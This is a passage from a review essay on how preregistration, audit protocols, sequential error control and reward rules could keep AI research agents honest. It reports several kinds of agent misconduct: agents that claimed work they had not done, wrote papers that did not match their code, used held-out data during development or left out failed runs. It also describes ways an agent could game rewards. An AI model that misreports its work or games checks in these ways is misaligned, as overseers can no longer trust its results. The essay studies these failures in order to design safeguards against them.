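Vaccaro proposes a registration form on which researchers list their exact prompts and model versions, label each analysis as confirmatory or exploratory, and report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. An agent's log could provide that count automatically.

### A public registry of AI-generated hypotheses

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose a central, public registry where AI scientists would have to file each hypothesis in machine-readable form before starting any simulation or automated laboratory test. They argue that when filing takes only one program call, anyone who skips it must be doing so deliberately. Without such a rule, they expect agents to multiply selective reporting far beyond what peer reviewers can handle.

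They also want to use the registry to train better agents. Because of publication bias, models trained on published papers learn little about what scientists tried and abandoned. A record of failed hypotheses would fill part of that gap, and developers could use it to reward agents for proposing something different.

Agents do seem to need that encouragement. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 models from four companies 102 papers on materials science and biology, and asked for new hypotheses that extended them. For the materials papers, taking ten hypotheses from ten different models instead of from one raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6. This similarity strengthens the case for a shared registry. If agents in 20 laboratories each test the same false idea once, with a 5% false-positive rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets a positive result. That laboratory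 could truthfully report a single test, and only a shared registry would show the other 19 tests.

The paper also cites evidence that agents respond badly to refutation. Ríos-García and colleagues examined more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. According to Bisht and colleagues, the agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised their beliefs after refutation in only 26% of cases. This supports keeping a public record, because other people can act on a failed test that the agent ignored. It doesn't show that registration would make the agent itself more responsive. A registration call is part of the scaffold, which accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in task success in the same study, compared with 41.4% for the underlying model's reasoning ability.

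A harder problem is that an agent at the start of an open-ended search has no hypothesis to file. If the rules demand one, the agent will probably invent one. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), a paper by the developers of the agent platform AFS at IdeaHorizon, describes a check that required a numerical threshold for refuting a hypothesis. On a historical topic with nothing to measure, the model declared that a 30-year gap would weaken the hypothesis and a 20-year gap would refute it. A registry for agents would therefore need an entry type for exploration, like the one in the Animal Study Registry. Bisht and his co-authors have not built their registry, and they acknowledge that getting everyone to agree to it and comply would be difficult.

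### Where the two phases fit agents badly

An agent's language model may have learned about the holdout data before the operator set it aside, because its training text may include the dataset, papers that analysed it and online discussions of the results. Hiding the file from the agent doesn't remove anything the model learned from these sources. Economists who use public labour surveys have a milder version of this problem, because they have read far less text than a language model is trained on.

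Many agents also keep notes from one project to the next. AFS, for instance, stores lessons in a memory file and passes the relevant ones to later runs. If a lesson came from a holdout, that holdout is no longer unseen data for any run that receives the lesson. An operator can delete a memory file but can't easily remove what a model learned in training, so the safest test data are those collected after training ended.

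Agents can also produce hypotheses much faster than anyone can collect such data. Suppose an agent registers 100 hypotheses a day for 30 days and tests them all on the 400 people from the earlier example. With a Bonferroni correction for 3,000 tests, the chance of detecting a real effect of 0.3 standard deviations falls from 85% to about 10%. The mismatch can be far larger in laboratory science, where a single attempt to synthesise a material can take months. Bisht and colleagues note that the AI system GNoME predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, and that experimenters had independently made 736 of them, about one in 3,000, by the time of publication.

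The human schemes are also designed for researchers who move from exploring to testing once, or a few times. An agent may run an experiment, look at the result and change its hypothesis many times in a day. No journal could review each change. Software could register every change, but the weakness of incremental registration would be much worse at this speed. An agent that tests 100 false hypotheses a day at the 5% level will almost certainly "confirm" at least one each day.

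Finally, results may change what the agent should look for. Bisht and colleagues give the example of searching for solid electrolytes, the materials that carry ions through a solid-state battery. Suppose a promising candidate conducts far worse in the laboratory than in the simulation. An agent with a fixed goal, such as close agreement between simulation and experiment, might discard the material. A good scientist would consider whether the simulation was wrong, and might spend the next month fixing it. Bisht and colleagues recommend that agents register their hypotheses and also work with objectives that shift during a project. This leaves open how an agent should revise a registered hypothesis when its objective changes.

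The problems with training data and the supply of fresh data would remain however well an agent documented its work. The frequent changes of direction are easier to handle, because a plan can list in advance which changes the agent may make.

### Study contracts

Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, a preprint that nobody has yet peer reviewed, propose that a person approve a study contract before a research agent starts its experiments. They write the contract as

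$$C_v = (Q, D, A, M, R, O, H, \Pi)$$

where $v$ is the version number. $Q$ is the question and the scope of the claims that the study may support. $D$ identifies the data, $A$ lists the arms (the methods or treatments that the agent will compare), and $M$ gives the measures and decision rules. $R$ lists the expected runs, $O$ specifies the evidence that each claim requires, and $H$ records who approved what. The last item, $\Pi$, is the adaptation policy, a rule that says which changes of course the agent may make by itself and which need fresh approval.

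Waks and Glocker freeze a policy instead of the exact sequence of experiments. The policy specifies which decisions may depend on earlier results, what the agent may search through, when it must stop, and how the number of runs may change. To do something outside the policy, the agent can request an amendment or open an exploratory fork, whose claims have a lower status.

An agent might compare a new way of training image classifiers with an old one, using 12 random starting points for each, under a contract that lists the 24 runs. The policy lets the agent repeat a crashed run twice and use practice data to choose among three settings. Halfway through, the agent notices that the new method helps mainly with blurred photographs. It can't change the approved study to focus on them, but it can explore them immediately in a fork and later propose a new contract to test the idea on other pictures.

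The list of runs makes it harder to omit failed runs. If 20 of the 24 runs succeed, the record must still account for all 24, so the agent can't describe the study as 20 successful runs. Repeating a run doesn't add to the total.

A frozen policy could also help control false positives, if it limits the agent's choices enough that the possible paths can be counted. With three decisions and four options each, there are 4³, or 64, possible paths. A final test at a threshold of 0.05/64, or about 0.0008, keeps the overall false positive rate below 5% whichever path the agent takes. The same reasoning bounded the number of possible histories for the reusable holdout. This correction doesn't help when a policy simply lets the agent follow promising leads, and such a policy would be as hard to review as a vague Stage 1 plan.

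The main argument for contracts is that reviewers who see only the finished study can't know what the researcher had promised. A study with a file missing from its results is defective if the approved plan required that file, but may be fine if the plan made it optional. Even an excellent reviewer can't tell which is the case from the results alone.

Waks and Glocker illustrated this with eight pairs of study packages that they wrote themselves, one clean and one with a deliberate fault in each pair. A simple program with access to the approved plan caught all eight faults and blocked none of the clean versions. They also showed the packages, one at a time and without the plan, to 18 language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models could report a fault, call the package clean or abstain.

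| Package | Judgments | Reported a defect | Called it clean | Abstained | Technical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a fault | 144 | 104 | 0 | 32 | 8 |
| Clean | 144 | 1 | 74 | 63 | 6 |

At least 16 of the 18 models caught each of the six faults that left a contradiction in the package, such as arms with unequal budgets. Nearly all the misses came from two faults in which a required item was missing. Only two models reported that the description of how the data were split was missing, and only one reported a missing results file.

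This fits the argument, but the comparison was uneven, as the two researchers acknowledge. The program had both the approved plan and a rule written for the particular fault, while the prompt told the models to abstain if they lacked enough information. The models might have done just as well if they had been given the plan. The 288 judgments also cover only eight invented pairs, and no agent was trying to get around the rules.

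Little of the adaptation policy is in operation. The software can enforce limits on attempts and retries, and the two researchers used this feature in one recorded test. They have specified rules for early stopping and other adaptive decisions but have not implemented them.

AFS applies some of the same ideas in complete projects. According to *Research-Native by Construction*, an experiment on the platform can't start until its preregistration is frozen. An agent can amend the plan if it gives a reason, and the software keeps the old version and computes the differences. When the agent studies existing records, it can label a run exploratory, but that run can't satisfy any of the conditions in the frozen plan.

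The developers say they have run 35 numbered campaigns on the platform, and they describe two completed ones. In one, an unattended simulation study refuted its registered hypothesis by comparison with an exact solution. They also report a failure of the automatic checks, in which an agent recorded evidence for 12 registered conditions but added a question number to each label, so the software matched none of them and blocked the agent from writing the paper. This is the developers' own account, with no comparison against other systems, so it shows that an agent can work under such rules but not that its findings are more reliable.

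### Testing on a model that does not exist yet

A plan gives the most protection when it covers something nobody could have examined yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) applies this to studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, such as by sorting thousands of documents into categories. In these studies, researchers can keep changing the prompt until the model gives the labels they want. Under the proposed protocol, they finalize the whole procedure using current models, register it with a rule for which future models qualify, and run it once on the first qualifying model to be released.

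The team tried this on two tasks where the right answer was known to be "no effect". In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the true share is presumably zero. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day was lower in calories. The later day was lower about half the time. The team used 11 configurations, which differed in wording, whether the prompt included examples, how random the answers were and how many items the model saw at once. A configuration counted as producing a false effect if the model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written or chose the later day in at least 53% of pairs.

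Across 20 models, the configurations produced 23 false effects on the reviews, and 17 of these (74%) disappeared on the next model. For the diaries, 32 of 44 (73%) disappeared. The team registered its own study on March 25, 2026, when seven configurations were producing false effects on the latest model. Only one of the seven did so again on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model to appear afterwards.

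The researchers then repeated the procedure on five more models. The table's totals exclude configurations that gave unusable output, and the last column shows how many of each model's false effects disappeared on the next model with usable output.

| Later model | False effects, reviews | False effects, diaries | Gone on the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 2 of 11 | 3 of 11 | 4 of 5 |
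| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 11 | 1 of 11 | 0 of 1 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0 of 11 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 7 | No usable output | None to check |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | No later model |

Four of the six models still produced a false effect under at least one configuration. A researcher who waited for a newer model but didn't commit to a configuration could therefore have tried different configurations again and often found a false effect.

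In the diary results, a false effect on one model recurred on the next in 12 of 44 cases (27%), while 44 of all 184 usable results (24%) crossed the threshold. A configuration that produced a false effect on one model was therefore hardly more likely than any other to produce one on the next, and the protocol depends on this. But most of the false effects were small, and only two of the 184 results reached 59%, the level that Thomas and colleagues give for significance at 5% in a one-sided test. It is less clear how well the protocol would stop a researcher who had found a prompt with a strong, consistent bias.

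When the team built real differences into the diary data, a test with the next model detected them about as often as a repeat with the same model. Somebody who registered on a random day during the study would have waited a median of about ten days, which is acceptable for a final test but far too long for an agent that changes direction every hour.

An agent can't have memorised the behaviour of a model that doesn't exist yet. However, the new model may have been trained on the documents it has to label, because old peer reviews and food diaries are available online. The protocol also helps only when a language model does the measuring, so it doesn't help an agent that studies proteins with a mass spectrometer. Thomas and colleagues propose building it into autonomous research systems, but they tested it on classification tasks that people had set up. The same principle could work for other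 agents if they committed to an analysis before the data existed, for example by planning how to analyse next month's hospital admissions.

### The Discovery Certification Protocol

Contracts and next-model tests both begin with a plan for a particular analysis. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, instead let the agent explore freely and audit what it produces. If an agent runs 87 experiments and then presents a program that scores well, the program may really be good, but the same model might have written one just as good without any experiments. Their Discovery Certification Protocol uses three tests, called gates, to separate the question of whether the program is good from the question of whether the model needed the experiments to write it.

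Before the agent starts, the auditors register the task, the model, the budget, the scoring rule and the statistical analysis. They don't need to register a hypothesis. The agent chooses its final result before it sees any score on the sealed test data.

At Gate 1, the auditors check that the result beats a baseline on the sealed data. The lower confidence limit for the improvement must exceed a minimum set in advance.

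At Gate 2, they give fresh copies of the same model the same starting information and budget, along with any web pages the first agent read. These challengers don't receive the first agent's notes or any new measurements. If even one of them comes within a small margin of the original score, by any valid method, the claim fails. If none does, the auditors calculate an upper limit on how often a challenger could succeed. When the true chance of success is $p$, the chance that all $n$ challengers fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to a permitted error of 0.01 and solving for $p$ with 96 challengers gives

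$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.01^{1/96} \approx 0.047$$

So the auditors can say with 99% confidence that a challenger would succeed less than 5% of the time.

Gate 3 is an optional test of whether the experimental results helped. Pairs of agents continue from the same saved point. In each pair, one agent receives truthful measurements and the other receives neutral messages without measurements. The auditors compare how well the two groups do, and use a separate set of problems to check that the neutral messages don't themselves distort the agents' behaviour.

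Gate 2 also gives some protection against memorised answers, because the challengers have had the same training as the first agent. If the first agent simply remembered the solution, some of the 96 challengers would probably remember it too. A solution that is rarely recalled could still go undetected. If each challenger had a 1% chance of success, all 96 would fail 38% of the time.

The team tried the protocol on agents built from DeepSeek models. In one task, an agent reduced the work a database had to do by 89%. None of 96 challengers came close to that reduction, and all 30 agents given truthful feedback reached the target, compared with none of the 30 given neutral feedback. In another task, a puzzle about packing items under several limits, the claim failed because a challenger matched the first agent's score without its experiments.

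Two audits used real data, one on yacht hulls and one on radar signals. In each, the agent had to map how 16 versions of a prediction method performed. It was given two values, measured eight more and predicted the remaining six. Both results passed the first two gates, but when new agents repeated the yacht task with truthful feedback, only nine of 30 reached the original score. Passing Gate 2 therefore shows that a result was hard to reach without experiments, but doesn't show that the agent can produce it reliably. Gate 3 was inconclusive for both datasets.

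These tasks suited the protocol well. Challengers had to guess values the first agent had measured, so experiments were almost bound to help. The researchers also ran all the audits themselves, and no independent body has issued a certificate. The two largest controlled audits cost about $54 and $61, which seems reasonable for a result someone plans to publish.

Because the protocol requires no hypothesis, it leaves more room for exploration than most schemes for human researchers. But it does require a score that everyone accepts in advance. If an agent sets out to find a better battery material and ends up discovering a fault in the simulation, the auditors will have registered no score for that discovery, even though it is valuable.

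### Error control for a stream of tests

Ning and colleagues divide a fixed error budget among audits in advance, and every audit that starts uses up its share, even if nobody finishes it. This stops a developer from repeating audits until one passes. Dividing the budget is harder when nobody knows how many tests there will be, which is usually the case for an agent that explores and tests all day.

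Alpha-investing, which the statisticians Dean Foster and Robert Stine published in 2008, lets the budget grow when the agent makes discoveries. The agent starts with a small budget, called "wealth", and chooses a significance threshold $\alpha_j$ for each test. If the test doesn't reject the null hypothesis, the agent's wealth falls by $\alpha_j/(1-\alpha_j)$. If it does, a reward is added to the agent's wealth. The threshold must be low enough that the possible loss doesn't exceed the agent's current wealth.

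For example, let the starting wealth be 0.0475 and the reward 0.05. An agent that pays 0.01 for each failure can test at a threshold of about 0.0099. Four failures in a row leave it with 0.0075, too little for another test at that level. If instead it fails three times and then succeeds, it has

$$0.0475 - 3 \times 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.0675$$

which pays for six more failures. With these settings, the expected number of false discoveries is at most 5% of the expected total number of discoveries plus 0.95. An agent that makes many discoveries can therefore expect about one in 20 of them, at most, to be false. Bonferroni offers the stronger promise of probably no false discoveries at all, but with 3,000 tests it demands a threshold of about 0.00002 for each.

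Alpha-investing works well when real effects are fairly common and badly when they are rare, because the agent soon runs low on alpha-wealth. Stricter thresholds would make the wealth last longer but miss more real effects. The guarantee also requires each test to keep its stated error rate regardless of earlier results. Fresh data meet this condition, but a holdout the agent has already consulted generally doesn't.

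E-values deal with a different problem, in which the agent keeps gathering evidence about one hypothesis and wants to stop whenever the evidence looks strong enough. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if there is no effect, like the payoff of a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis at fair or unfavourable odds. A gambler who starts with one dollar and reinvests everything in such bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. An agent can likewise multiply the e-values from successive tests and declare a discovery if the product reaches 20, with a false positive rate of at most 5% however long it continues.

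One way to turn a p-value into an e-value is

$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

Suppose an agent tests four consequences of a hypothesis on separate data and obtains p-values of 0.04, 0.01, 0.5 and 0.02.

| Test | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 3.5 | 31 |

The agent can stop after the fourth test. It must include the disappointing third one, and it may use the earlier results to decide what to test next.

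POPPER, a system that Kexin Huang, Ying Jin and colleagues presented in 2025, applies this method with language model agents. A user supplies a broad hypothesis, for instance that a certain gene affects an immune response. One agent designs a test of something the hypothesis implies, and another writes and runs the analysis. The system keeps testing and combines the results as e-values until it has enough evidence or reaches a limit on the number of tests. The developers tried it in six domains, including biology, economics and sociology, and reported that it controlled errors well. They also found that it performed about as well as human scientists on complex biological hypotheses, in a tenth of the time.

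The mathematics doesn't guarantee that an agent chooses good tests. If the agent tests a consequence that would hold even if the hypothesis were false, the e-values can grow without supporting the hypothesis. Scheel et al. made the same complaint about psychologists whose measurements don't follow from their theories. POPPER also starts from an existing hypothesis. If that hypothesis came from searching the data used to test it, the first test is already compromised.

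E-values also don't correct for the number of hypotheses tested. An agent that tests 100 false hypotheses, each against a threshold of 20, could still report up to five false discoveries on average. It could use alpha-investing to set a significance level for each hypothesis and e-values to accumulate the evidence. In the earlier example, a significance level of 0.0099 would require the product of the e-values to reach about 101 instead of 20.

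### What has run on working agents

Some of these designs exist as working systems, while others are only plans or have been tested without a research agent.

| Design | What people have tried | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of AI-generated hypotheses (Bisht and colleagues) | Nothing yet | The whole registry |
| Study contracts (Waks and Glocker) | A check on eight invented pairs; retry limits in one recorded test | Most of the adaptation policy; trials with agents that try to maximise a score |
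| AFS (*Research-Native by Construction*) | Complete projects by working agents, described by the developers | A comparison with other systems |
| Testing on the next model (Thomas and colleagues) | Two classification tasks | Use inside research agents |
| Discovery Certification Protocol (Ning and colleagues) | Audits of working agents, run by the protocol's designers | Independent certification |
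| Sequential e-values (POPPER) | Working agents that test a hypothesis supplied by a user | Control over how agents find their hypotheses |

Alpha-investing is an established statistical method, but it was not designed for research agents. It requires a reliable count of the tests an agent has run, which the scaffold could keep.

The trials provide much more evidence about testing than about exploring. POPPER starts with a hypothesis, and the certification audits start with a fixed score. AFS allows exploratory runs, but its developers have not measured whether these help agents find more, or better, hypotheses. The exploratory fork in a study contract would give an agent the most freedom to change its aim, but nobody has yet reported how agents behave when given such a fork.

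## What an agent's exploratory phase could be rewarded for

An agent in an exploratory fork still needs a reason to explore well. The operator could pay the agent when a reviewer approves its plan, or when it keeps a complete exploration log. The operator could also pay for surprising findings, for claims that later pass a test on data the agent did not control, or for such confirmed claims in proportion to their importance. (Payment here can be any reward, such as a training signal or a larger computing budget.)

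Suppose the agent can pursue one of two ideas. A small idea has a 60% chance of confirmation and is worth 1 if confirmed. A bold idea has a 5% chance and is worth 20. The table gives the average reward for each idea under each rule. The rules use different units, so rewards can be compared only within a row.

| Rule | Small idea | Bold idea | Results-blind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the plan | 1 | 1 | Yes |
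| Completeness of the log | 1 | 1 | Yes, if the auditor ignores what the agent found |
| Surprise | 0.40 | 0.05 | No |
| Later confirmation | 0.60 | 0.05 | No |
| Later confirmation, weighted by importance | 0.60 | 1.00 | No, though a judge can set the weight before the test |

### Approval of the plan and completeness of the log

An agent rewarded for getting a plan approved has no reason to hide a failure, but it also gains nothing by choosing a bold idea over a safer one. If reviewers are equally likely to approve either plan, the agent does best with the one that takes less work to write and carry out. It would also learn to avoid open-ended searches, since reviewers struggle to judge such proposals even when people write them.

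A good plan can also lead to poor research. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Chenglei Si and colleagues found that ideas from language models lost most of their apparent novelty once somebody carried them out. An operator could withhold part of the reward until the agent has done the work competently, much as Stage 2 reviewers check a Registered Report, but then somebody has to define competent exploration.

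Rewarding an agent for a complete log encourages it to record its failures, but it could still earn the full reward by running 1,000 pointless experiments and recording them all perfectly. Rewarding it for each entry would give it a reason to run them. Software can record most of the log automatically, so it makes more sense to require a complete log before giving any other reward than to reward the log itself.

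### Surprise as a reward

In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) built a system that explores a dataset without a research question and uses surprise to decide where to look next. They chose surprise partly because earlier research had found that improbable combinations of ideas often have scientific impact. The system asks a language model several times whether a hypothesis is true, runs an analysis, shows the model the result and asks again. It counts a surprise when the model's average belief crosses 50%. A tree search then favours lines of inquiry that have produced many surprises, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

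The team gave the system 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics and let it try up to 500 hypotheses on each. It found 5% to 29% more surprises than other ways of searching, and 67% of its surprises also surprised people with graduate training in science or engineering. When the team replaced the reward with the model's own rating of how surprising, interesting or useful a hypothesis was, that figure fell to between 11% and 21%.

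However, rewarding surprise did no better than using the other rewards at finding hypotheses that people considered interesting or useful. People rated 73% of the resulting hypotheses interesting and 79% useful, compared with 73% to 76% and 78% to 80% for the other rewards. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too vague to guide a search. Alternatively, surprise may have little to do with value.

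If the model's beliefs match the true odds, a reward for surprise favors the small idea in the example over the bold one. The model starts out 60% confident in the small idea, so its belief crosses 50% only if the test refutes the idea, which happens 40% of the time. It starts out 5% confident in the bold idea, so its belief crosses 50% only if the test confirms the idea, which happens 5% of the time. The small idea is therefore eight times as likely to earn the reward, and only when it is wrong. Consistent with this, more of AutoDiscovery's surprises came from hypotheses the model had believed than from ones it had doubted.

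Paying for information instead of surprise has a similar effect. The expected information from a decisive test, in bits, is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p), \qquad H(0.60) \approx 0.97, \qquad H(0.05) \approx 0.29$$

The expected reward is highest when the chance of confirmation is 50%, so the agent would look for questions with nearly even odds, whether or not anyone cares about the answers. An operator could give the agent this expected reward before the test, which would make the rule results-blind and close to what Jacobs recommends to human reviewers. But the operator would have to trust someone's estimate of the odds.

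A more practical problem with AutoDiscovery was that it asked for the model's prior belief without showing it earlier findings, so a hypothesis that followed from one of them could count as a fresh surprise. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) addressed this in a follow-up, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, by showing the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its prior. The number of surprises in a run of 200 hypotheses fell 37%, from about 85 to 53. Human experts judged that earlier findings already bore on a somewhat smaller share of the original system's surprises, 13 of 44 in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

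The obvious remedy is to pay only for what remains surprising after the update, but this made almost no difference to how many such findings the system produced. The number rose by about 31% when the team also changed how the system chose hypotheses, by skipping those that earlier findings had largely settled and preferring those least like anything it had tried. So a better measure of discovery didn't improve the search by itself. (The reward in these experiments guided a search and did not train the model, which might respond differently.)

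### The noisy television

Researchers had met a cruder version of the problem in agents that learn to play games. A curiosity-driven agent is rewarded for observations it predicted badly, which encourages it to visit unfamiliar places. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained such agents in 54 simulated environments without any other reward, and many learned to play well. But if an agent's surroundings are random, its predictions never improve and the reward never runs out. With a reward of $-\log_2 p$ for an observation of probability $p$, an agent gets nothing for opening a door once it has learned that the door always opens, but it gets about 10 bits every time it presses a button that switches a television to one of 1,000 equally likely channels.

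The team tested this in a maze of nine rooms. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while agents that also had a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and let the agents change the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal after long training.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this problem, and the first proposed solution, to Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. He suggested rewarding an agent for a fall in its prediction error instead of for the error itself, so that it would get no reward for pure noise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes a recent method of this kind. In a test with handwritten digits, its rewards for predictable and random changes both fell to zero after about 150 steps, while a rival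 method took about 400.

A research agent rewarded for surprise could keep earning reward from chance variation in its data, as it could from static on a television. False leads like those in the protein laboratory's search could surprise the agent's model even though it was right to doubt them. The operator could instead reward only surprises that recur in fresh data, by analogy with Schmidhuber's solution.

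Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, also accept that a change in belief isn't necessarily progress. Their system, EpiCompass, keeps a tree of hypotheses with the evidence for and against each, and records what none of them explains. The model drafts four new hypotheses at a time and picks the one it estimates will be most informative, either about existing explanations or about where to look next. On three sets of simulated experiments with a hidden law, EpiCompass did better than simpler agents and an adapted version of POPPER under the same limits on experiments. These tasks have known answers, so nobody had to decide whether a law was worth finding. The model also makes its own estimate of how informative a hypothesis will be, so an operator who used that estimate as a reward would let the agent set its own reward.

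### Later confirmation

If the operator rewards only claims that hold up on data the agent did not control, nobody has to judge the exploration, and the agent can search however it likes, as with a holdout. This is a considerable advantage over the other rules.

The drawback is that the small idea now earns 12 times as much as the bold one. A claim that everybody already believes would earn even more, so the operator also needs to test for novelty. Without a submission fee, an agent could submit 100 false claims and expect to be rewarded for five. A fee of 0.10 per test would make false claims unprofitable, but the bold idea would also lose out, because its average reward is only 0.05.

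Weighting the reward by importance corrects this, because the bold idea's expected reward becomes 0.05 × 20 = 1.00, compared with 0.60 for the small idea. The agent prefers the bold idea as long as the judge values it at more than 12, since 0.05 × 12 = 0.60. If the judge undervalued it at 10, the agent would prefer small ideas again.

The weights also increase the average reward for false claims. If the judge valued a false grand claim at 20, it would earn an average of 1.00 with a test at the 5% level, as much as the bold idea and more than the small one. At a threshold of 0.001, the false claim would earn only 0.02, but the operator would need a larger sample to keep the same chance of confirming a true one. The operator should therefore use stricter tests for claims with large weights.

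The judge can set the weight after the agent has made its claim but before anyone tests it. This leaves room for chance discoveries, which nobody could have valued at the start, and prevents confirmation from inflating the claim's apparent importance. The reward still depends on the result, though, and it arrives rarely. An agent that pursues 20 bold ideas has a 36% chance of seeing none confirmed, so it may need many attempts to learn that such ideas are worth pursuing.

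### Two questions from unpublished papers

The weighted rule depends on someone being able to recognise important work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) wanted judges who knew the subject unusually well, so they used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public. They gave these questions to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new tabular data no longer resemble the data a model was trained on. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to the language model and a separate computing budget. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's attempt as a conference submission.

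The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They objected to hand-picked or artificial data, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and almost unreadable prose. They had found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents handled the engineering, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce their results. The research team found no significant attempt to misrepresent the findings. Both projects would probably have earned a reward given for an approved plan or a complete log.

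The agents mainly failed at exploring. The team had set a minimum time for it because agents in earlier trials had settled on an approach too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both began with their most ambitious ideas, dropped them within ten hours after small, weak experiments, and never fundamentally changed course again. Dropping ideas this way affects any reward based on importance. If a weak first experiment makes an agent abandon two-thirds of the bold ideas that would have been confirmed, the average reward for a bold idea falls from 1.00 to 0.33. The agent would then get more reward from small ideas, even though the operator had weighted the bold ones generously.

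Other AI systems reviewed the agents' work and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But they mixed the serious objections with minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Since both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

There were only two projects. The reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI system had written the papers. Some members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, on different software, showed many of the same failures. Ordinary blind review would avoid some of these biases but is very noisy. When NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two committees, in 2014 and again in 2021, the committees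 disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

### Fifteen open problems

Lee and colleagues tried to make the judgment easier by asking scientists to set the standard beforehand. Ten scientists, nearly all with present or past ties to United States national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed what each would have to contain to succeed. The problems are in fields including quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. About half are exploratory, such as finding where a method fails. Nine agents attempted every problem, with no time limit and up to five rounds to review and improve their work.

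None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity condition, most often because the paper did not match its code, the numbers contradicted the records, or the agent claimed work it had not done. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, passed the integrity condition on 11 of its 15 papers. A single failed item was enough to fail a whole condition. If passing 90% of the items had been enough, GPT-6 Astra would have met the scientists' standard for success on four papers. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its lead over the other agents should be treated with some caution.

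These failures affect several of the reward rules. In 128 submissions, a required file or record, such as a dated plan or a list of the agent's attempts, was missing or inadequate. An operator who rewards complete logs therefore can't rely on the agent to compile them. In 23 submissions, the agent had used held-out data during development, so a confirmation rule needs data the agent can't access.

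To check the automated judge, the team asked the scientists to criticise some of the papers without knowing which agent had written them. The team then compared each criticism with the judge's verdicts.

| Subject of the criticism | Criticisms by experts | Covered by the judge's checklist | Judge agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met the goal | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 125 | 104 |
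| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 55 | 35 |

The judge reliably recognised whether a paper had done what the scientist asked, but it matched fewer than half of the criticisms about quality and impact. In one case it credited a paper for comparing its method with several earlier ones, whereas the expert had complained that the paper only summarised earlier work and did not use it to explain the new method.

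An operator could reasonably let such a judge decide whether an agent has met conditions that a scientist wrote down. Deciding whether a claim is worth 1 or 20 is much closer to judging impact, so the operator would still need scientists for that, probably several for each claim, given how often the NeurIPS committees disagreed.

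## Where gaming enters between exploring and testing

Even if scientists judge the importance of claims well, rewarding confirmed claims works only if the confirmation is real. A person or an agent can get a false claim confirmed by failing to keep exploring separate from testing, which tends to happen at six points. Sometimes this is gaming, in which the researcher knows what the rule is for and gets around it anyway. Often it is drift, in which results influence choices that shouldn't depend on them, although nobody means to mislead.

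| Weak point, in order of time | How it happens by drift | How it happens by gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Registering a prediction already seen in the data | A researcher forgets that a pilot study suggested the idea | A researcher finishes the analysis and then files the plan |
| Registering in loose terms | Nobody thinks about outliers until some appear | The author keeps the outcome vague so that several results will fit |
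| Registering many claims and reporting the successes | Failed studies seem too dull to write up | A team files 50 claims under unrelated titles |
| Letting knowledge of the holdout leak into exploration | A colleague mentions what the other half of the data looks like | Someone opens the file early |
| Selective logging | A crashed run seems too trivial to record | An agent or a person deletes the failures |
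| Stating a finding under an exploratory label | The caveat disappears as the authors shorten the abstract | The authors count on few people reading past the abstract |

Penalties may deter gaming, but they do little about drift, because researchers who drift think they are following the rules. Removing the researcher's control over the data or the record helps prevent both.

### Predictions made after seeing the data

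A time-stamp shows when somebody filed a plan, but not what they knew at the time. Researchers may legitimately take a prediction from a pilot study, as long as they test it on other data. Suppose a hypothesis is false but passed a test at the 5% level in a pilot with 100 people. It has a 5% chance of passing again in 100 new people. If the researcher adds the pilot to the new data and tests all 200 people together, the combined result, in standard errors, is

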